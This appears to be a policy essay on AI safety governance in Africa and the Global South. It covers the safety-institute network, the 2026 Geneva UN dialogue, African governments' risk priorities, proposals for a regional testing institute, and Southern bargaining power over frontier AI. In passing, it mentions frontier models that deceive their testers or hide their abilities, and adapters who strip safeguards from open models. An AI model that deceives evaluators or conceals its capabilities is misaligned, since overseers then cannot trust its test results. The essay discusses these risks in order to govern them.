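The international network of AI safety institutes organised the joint test in ten languages. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues listed ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India wasn't on the list, although it had its own institute. A year later, African participation was still limited to one country, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a 2026 study of African AI policy by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan.

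Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, took part in the network's launch in the United States in November 2024, so Wiaterek and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote in May 2025 of Africa's "exclusion" from the network's discussions. Still, one Kenyan envoy is poorly placed to report on how AI systems perform in Niger or Mozambique.

More Southern countries take part in reviewing evidence. Wiaterek and her co-authors report that representatives of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya were among the advisers to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations scientific panel includes a co-author of the African agenda for AI safety. But reviewers can only assess tests that somebody has run, so even a panel with many Ethiopian members would have no results to discuss if nobody had tested a model in Oromo.

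### What happened in Geneva

In July 2026, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres argued that if countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety will spread along with the technology. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is.

By her account, the session on safety never settled that question because it was about making national rules compatible. Scientists warned that frontier models can deceive people, and a middle group of countries wanted common standards. Most Southern governments talked about power and capacity instead. Pakistan's delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. A South African speaker demanded rules that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister pointed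 out that the few places with most of the AI infrastructure also produce most of the evidence about AI's risks.

The minister's argument is the most useful of these for deciding what to do next, because the minister identifies a cause that governments can change. The minister also explains how a fair-minded institute could overlook a danger. Pakistan's complaint is about who writes the rules, and a government could accept it without changing any of its tests.

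The United Nations panel presented its preliminary report at the same meeting. According to Orembo's summary, the panel attributes the South's greater risk to structural vulnerabilities, limited domestic AI infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. These causes need different remedies. For example, a country that built its own medical chatbot would depend less on foreign companies, but the chatbot could make just as many mistakes as an imported one.

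The AI Impact Summit in India ended with voluntary pledges by developers. Five months later, the Geneva dialogue brought governments into the discussion, but Orembo thinks it had limited capacity to deal with so many competing agendas. She expects its secretariat to rely on work others do before the next round in New York, which gives African researchers a reason to have evidence ready.

Campaigners wanted much more than better tests. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) made five demands of the dialogue:

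- End the extraction of labour, minerals, energy and water from the South for AI.
- Apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which comes from climate agreements and asks more of richer countries.
- Hold companies accountable for abuses in the production of data and AI.
- Govern data in a way that is fair between countries.
- Pay for public computing that the whole world can use.

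None of the five is about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Public computing could make safety research cheaper in poor countries, but it could also help someone train or adapt a dangerous model. Its managers would therefore need rules about who can use it and for what.

### China's "development first" view

China has helped set up a separate organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. By the end of July 2026, representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Most of the founding members are from the Global South.

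*AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), whose title means "AI governance: what do the countries of the Global South need?", is a commentary by two academics at China Agricultural University. It was published in the state newspaper Global Times and isn't a statement of government policy. They argue that discussions of model safety, deepfakes and ethics should take more account of farming, health care and poverty. In their view, the South's main problem is that digital services have spread faster than the local data, trained staff and public oversight needed to manage them, not that its technology is backward.

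Farming is their main example. If an AI system learns mostly from data on large farms, serves mainly people who can pay and can't recognise local crops or soils, it may make some farms more efficient while leaving smallholders further behind. The academics want governments to be able to assess such risks themselves instead of only buying the technology.

This is close to Orembo's view of deployment risk, but the Chinese commentary doesn't discuss surveillance or people's right to appeal, so a government could adopt the commentary's whole programme and still use AI against its critics.

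Southern campaigners do not necessarily regard China as an ally either. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance object to the dominance of both Chinese and American companies, which the two groups say together control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Segun and colleagues warn that African countries could become dependent on either Huawei or Microsoft.

### What African governments say about risk

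The fullest evidence on African governments' priorities comes from Iluobe and Selvan. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten countries and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the AU.

All the strategies present AI as a way to develop the economy. Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varies much more, as the table shows. The AU was rated medium to high on both measures.

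| Attention to safety | In the national strategy | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Ethiopia's AI strategy gives a fair amount of attention to safety, but its leaders' statements give it little. "Our slumber worries me more than AI," Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than governments can carry out, so leaders' statements may be a better guide to what ministers care about.

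Iluobe and Selvan divide the risks into two kinds. "Proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and privacy violations, come from systems already in use. "Structural" risks include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democracy, and advanced AI that pursues goals harmful to people. African governments talk mostly about proximate risks, and the literature says little about structural ones. Morocco is an exception, and Iluobe and Selvan say it has done more than any other African country to emphasise the risks of advanced AI.

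The boundary between proximate and structural risk is uncertain, though. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms. Iluobe and Selvan count these as proximate risks, but both involve foreign companies gaining power, which fits their definition of structural risk. Another reader might therefore have found more attention to structural risk in the same documents. The finding is more reliable for AI that escapes human control than for the concentration of power.

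The sample is also small, with about three statements for each government and the AU. Iluobe and Selvan rated the documents by reading them, and they don't report checking whether a second reader would give the same ratings. They left out some material because of language and translation problems. They didn't rate any rich countries, so the study can't show that African governments neglect long-term risks more than the governments of rich countries do. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so attention to safety is probably lower in the rest of the continent.

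### The 26.8% figure

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 138 countries. Africa had the lowest average score in this area.

The figure is less precise than it looks. A country counted if the researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or a non-government initiative. A university project could therefore put a country among the 11 even if its government had done nothing. The standard for government action could also be low. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three, and part of that evidence was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy to make systems safe.

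The figure is also old, because the researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, mostly before the first AI Safety Summit. South Africa's draft framework, which has a section on safety and security, was published in 2024, too late to be included. Iluobe and Selvan found at least medium attention to safety in seven of the thirteen strategies they read, but the two studies covered different countries and applied different standards, so comparing them doesn't measure how much has changed.

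African governments can also reduce some risks without a law on AI. Segun and colleagues report that 36 of Africa's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, although enforcement is often weak. A data protection authority with enough staff could use its existing powers to investigate an unfair credit-scoring system, but neither kind of law would help it find out whether a frontier model deceives its testers.

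### Why do long-term risks get so little attention?

One explanation is that safety is a luxury, which governments can turn to only after they have provided clinics, schools and electricity. The businessman Tony Elumelu has gone further, saying that Africa shouldn't be talking about AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity.

Iluobe and Selvan reply that some AI harms, such as disinformation and the misuse of surveillance, are already happening, so governments can't wait until they are richer to address them. This is a good reason to act on present harms, which governments already discuss, but a weaker reason to spend scarce money on the risk that AI systems could escape human control years from now.

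The ratings don't clearly show richer countries giving safety more attention, which we would expect if it were simply a luxury. Safety gets little attention in Egypt's strategy but a fair amount in those of Ethiopia and Rwanda, which are much poorer. Thirteen countries are too few to rule out the luxury explanation, but income clearly doesn't account for all the differences.

A government might also ignore long-term risks because it thinks it can't affect them. If only American and Chinese companies can build the most powerful models, a minister in Lusaka could share the fear of extinction and still see no use in spending money to prevent it. Politics probably matters too. Iluobe and Selvan point out that near-term harms have identifiable victims, fit existing laws and often affect politicians personally, as when someone makes a deepfake of a minister.

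Another explanation is that technology companies influence governments' priorities. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh that found that large technology companies shape policy agendas. This could happen in Africa, where governments want foreign investment, but Iluobe and Selvan give no example of a company persuading an African government to drop a safety measure.

Kenya fits this explanation poorly. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme there, according to Segun and colleagues. Yet Kenya pays more attention to safety than most of the countries in the study, and its strategy criticises the power of technology platforms. Comparing drafts of AI strategies with what companies asked for during consultations would provide stronger evidence.

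Governments may also suspect that safety rules would limit powerful technology to those who already have it. Pakistan's complaint in Geneva about who writes the standards is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. Iluobe and Selvan answer that the conflict between innovation and safety is "largely artificial", because badly governed AI will mostly benefit people who are already well off.

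Safety rules can affect Southern countries in different ways. Requiring a company to test a medical chatbot in Kinyarwanda may delay its launch by a few months, but the patients who wait also get a safer product. If a rule lets only a few approved organisations use the best model for finding security flaws, a small country's own defenders could lose access to it. Governments have good reason to be more suspicious of the second rule, even if it makes the world safer overall.

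### Would a regional institute help?

Few African countries could afford to build an institute like Britain's, so under most proposals they would pool money and experts. The three main proposals differ in who would run the shared institute and what it would do.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues | Not specified | Test African-built models, study risks across the continent and try to evaluate frontier models |
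| Wiaterek and colleagues | The Africa AI Council | Check that models in use meet safety standards and help countries build their own units |
| Orembo | The African Union | Pool scarce expertise to test systems in African conditions |

These aren't three independent endorsements, because Joanna Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu helped write both of the first two.

Wiaterek and colleagues chose the Africa AI Council, an initiative of a 40-country alliance, for its speed. But the council's main purpose is to help African economies benefit from AI, and the researchers expect it to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation. A safety team inside the council might have to report that a product the council was promoting was dangerous, so it would need the right to publish its findings without the council's approval.

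The AU has a broader membership, with 55 states, and has already made commitments on safety. The eleventh of the 15 action areas in its Continental AI Strategy covers technical standards for safety and security. The strategy also calls for an annual conference on AI safety and a group of experts on AI's effects on peace and security. According to Segun and colleagues, the AU has since appointed such a group. But the strategy includes little on technical safety measures, and its success depends on whether member states turn it into policies and laws.

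Whoever ran the institute would have difficulty getting access to models before their release. Orembo notes that existing institutes depend on voluntary agreements with companies for this access. Segun and colleagues put more emphasis on computing. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, which they argue makes it hard for African groups to evaluate frontier models. But testers of a commercial model use the company's computers, so they need few of their own. Local computers would matter more for testing large open models or working with confidential patient records.

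An African institute should therefore negotiate access to models before it buys much equipment. It could begin with models that health ministries are already considering, since a company that wants to sell to those ministries has a reason to cooperate.

### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues propose the institute as the second point of their plan. The first is to base AI policy on human rights and involve affected communities in decisions about AI. This would cover many harms that frontier safety tests leave out, such as the unfair denial of welfare benefits, but would give testers little guidance on how to detect a model that hides its abilities.

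The third point is to teach the public about AI through online courses, school lessons and media campaigns in many languages. This could help people question a faked recording of a relative asking for money. Segun and colleagues cite no trial that measured whether such lessons reduce fraud or the spread of false stories, so a ministry should test a course in a few districts before paying for a national campaign.

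The fourth is an early warning system to detect deepfakes and organised disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, with performance tests for more than 25 African languages. The language tests would be valuable on their own, because researchers could reuse them on each new model. The monitoring is riskier, because a government could use a tool for finding "incendiary narratives" to find its critics. Segun and colleagues themselves describe how Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts it disliked.

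Such a tool could also make many mistakes. Segun and colleagues report that in 2020, Meta's moderation software in the Middle East and North Africa wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. An independent group of journalists and peace workers could receive the warnings, and the system could exclude private messages. It would then miss some rumours but be much harder to turn into a surveillance programme.

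The last point is an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years. The AU's strategy already promises much the same thing, but Segun and colleagues would also have the forum publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model laws and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African countries. Joint negotiation may be the most valuable part of the plan, since companies will find it harder to ignore 55 governments than a single one such as Malawi's.

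Segun and colleagues don't give a budget or an order of priority. If money is limited, the language tests and a joint agreement on access to models should probably come first, because both would be useful even if the institute took years to open.

### What bargaining power do Southern countries have?

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that some Southern countries could affect whether anyone builds AI capable of causing a global catastrophe. It identifies four sources of influence: computing, data labelling, the adaptation of open models, and diplomacy. The paper includes Singapore in the Global South and gives India particular attention.

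Computing power gives influence to countries where companies might train powerful models. In 2023, India had 18 supercomputers built under a national programme, the best of which, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Abungu and colleagues suggest that a government could require anyone who uses a public supercomputer for a large training run to report it, and to pause if the model shows dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. The government could also require private data centres to check who their customers are, report large runs and accept random inspections.

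These rules would make sense wherever such training takes place, but companies could avoid them by training elsewhere. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa. Abungu and colleagues estimated that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts to host a leading training run. The largest runs have grown much larger since 2023, so fewer Southern sites would qualify than that estimate suggests. Abungu and colleagues also expect Southern governments to attract data centres with tax breaks and other incentives. A country competing for investment this way will be reluctant to impose inspections first, so neighbours would do better to adopt the same rules together.

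Data labelling gives influence to countries such as Kenya, where workers have rated or classified text for AI companies. Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages, better psychological support and higher taxes on the companies that employ these workers. These measures would make it more expensive to train models on human feedback and so, they argue, harder to build highly capable AI.

Paying data labellers more would probably have only a tiny effect on frontier AI development. If a company employs 1,000 labellers for 250 days a year at $15 a day, which is within the range that Abungu and colleagues report for Kenya, it spends $3.75 million a year on their wages. Doubling the workers' income would cost the company another $3.75 million, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion that Amazon said in 2023 it might invest in Anthropic.

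Higher costs could make AI less safe. Developers use human feedback partly to teach models to refuse harmful requests. If feedback costs more, a company might collect less of it, move the work to another country or replace people with AI. Abungu and colleagues recognise that rich companies may just pay, and that other training methods could replace human feedback. Their suggestion that donors use aid and loan conditions to encourage these taxes is also awkward in a paper about the South's own influence. Better wages and counselling are worth having for the workers' sake, whether or not they slow AI development.

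Anyone can download and adapt an open model. Developers in India, Singapore or elsewhere could make one more capable or remove its safeguards for much less than it costs to train a model from scratch. Abungu and colleagues propose that developers who adapt the most advanced open models assess the risks and report serious problems to the government. If the adapted model is about as capable as the leading models, they say it should also have built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and the developer should need official approval if the risk is severe or very uncertain.

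Such rules would catch careless developers more easily than criminals, who won't report what they are doing. But carelessness is also dangerous, because developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to a local language. Requiring developers to retest adapted models would protect local users immediately. Small teams could follow simpler rules than large companies, as Abungu and colleagues suggest. Governments would still need skilled officials to enforce the rules, and many lack them.

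Diplomacy has the strongest record of any form of influence. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, African governments, supported by Brazil, India and others, pressed for more freedom to protect public health. In 2001, World Trade Organization members confirmed that governments could license local companies to make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. Two years later, they allowed countries without enough factories to import medicines made this way.

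India had similar success at the Paris climate talks in 2015. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that rich countries should make the deepest cuts in emissions and that developing countries needed room to grow. The final agreement says developed countries should take the lead by making economy-wide cuts, but only encourages developing countries to move toward them.

Both examples show that Southern governments can change international rules, but in both they used their influence to loosen obligations that they thought would hold them back. They could do the same with AI. Abungu and colleagues warned in 2023 that governments might support weaker safety rules if they came to see highly capable AI as crucial for development. Three years later, Iluobe and Selvan found African governments describing AI in general in similar terms.

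Southern governments and campaigners have already used diplomacy on AI. Delegates in Geneva demanded rules suited to developing countries, and the campaigners' statement asked the United Nations to apply the climate principle of differentiated responsibilities to AI. The other sources of influence have been used less visibly. For example, the 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament came from labellers, not from a government trying to make AI safer.

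The climate principle would need adjusting for AI. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, so poor countries can emit a little more while rich ones cut a lot, but a dangerous model released from one country with weak rules could harm people everywhere. It would therefore be safer to base duties on what a developer does than on where it is. Anyone who trained a frontier model would face the strictest rules, whether in Bangalore or San Francisco, and a clinic in Malawi that used an existing model would face very few. Rich countries could still pay most of the cost of testing.

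### If others decide to slow AI down

If the United States, China and the leading companies agreed to slow the development of more capable models, Southern governments would live with the results even if none of them had taken part in the decision. A slower pace would give everyone more time to find ways to keep AI under control, but it could also delay new medicines or better forecasts for farmers. Countries that had counted on AI for growth might feel that others had excluded them just as they were starting to take part.

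How much they lost would depend on what slowed down. The AI tool in Nairobi's Penda clinics ran on an older model, so a pause in training new frontier models would have left it working. Restrictions on who could use existing models, or a steep rise in their price, could have shut it down. A Southern government could therefore support a pause in training while insisting that existing models stay available and affordable.

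The countries that made the deal might also need help from others to enforce it. If training stopped in Texas, a company could try to continue in a data centre abroad. Before 2023, Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity in India over the following ten years. If those plans went ahead, inspectors would need to look in India too.

Abungu and colleagues warn that governments left out of talks on AI will become suspicious and may not support what others agree. India would have reason to object to a deal made without it, because it wants to be a world leader in AI and has a history of speaking for countries that want lighter obligations. It could also offer to inspect data centres on its territory and ask in return to see the safety tests behind a pause and to have a vote on when the pause should end.
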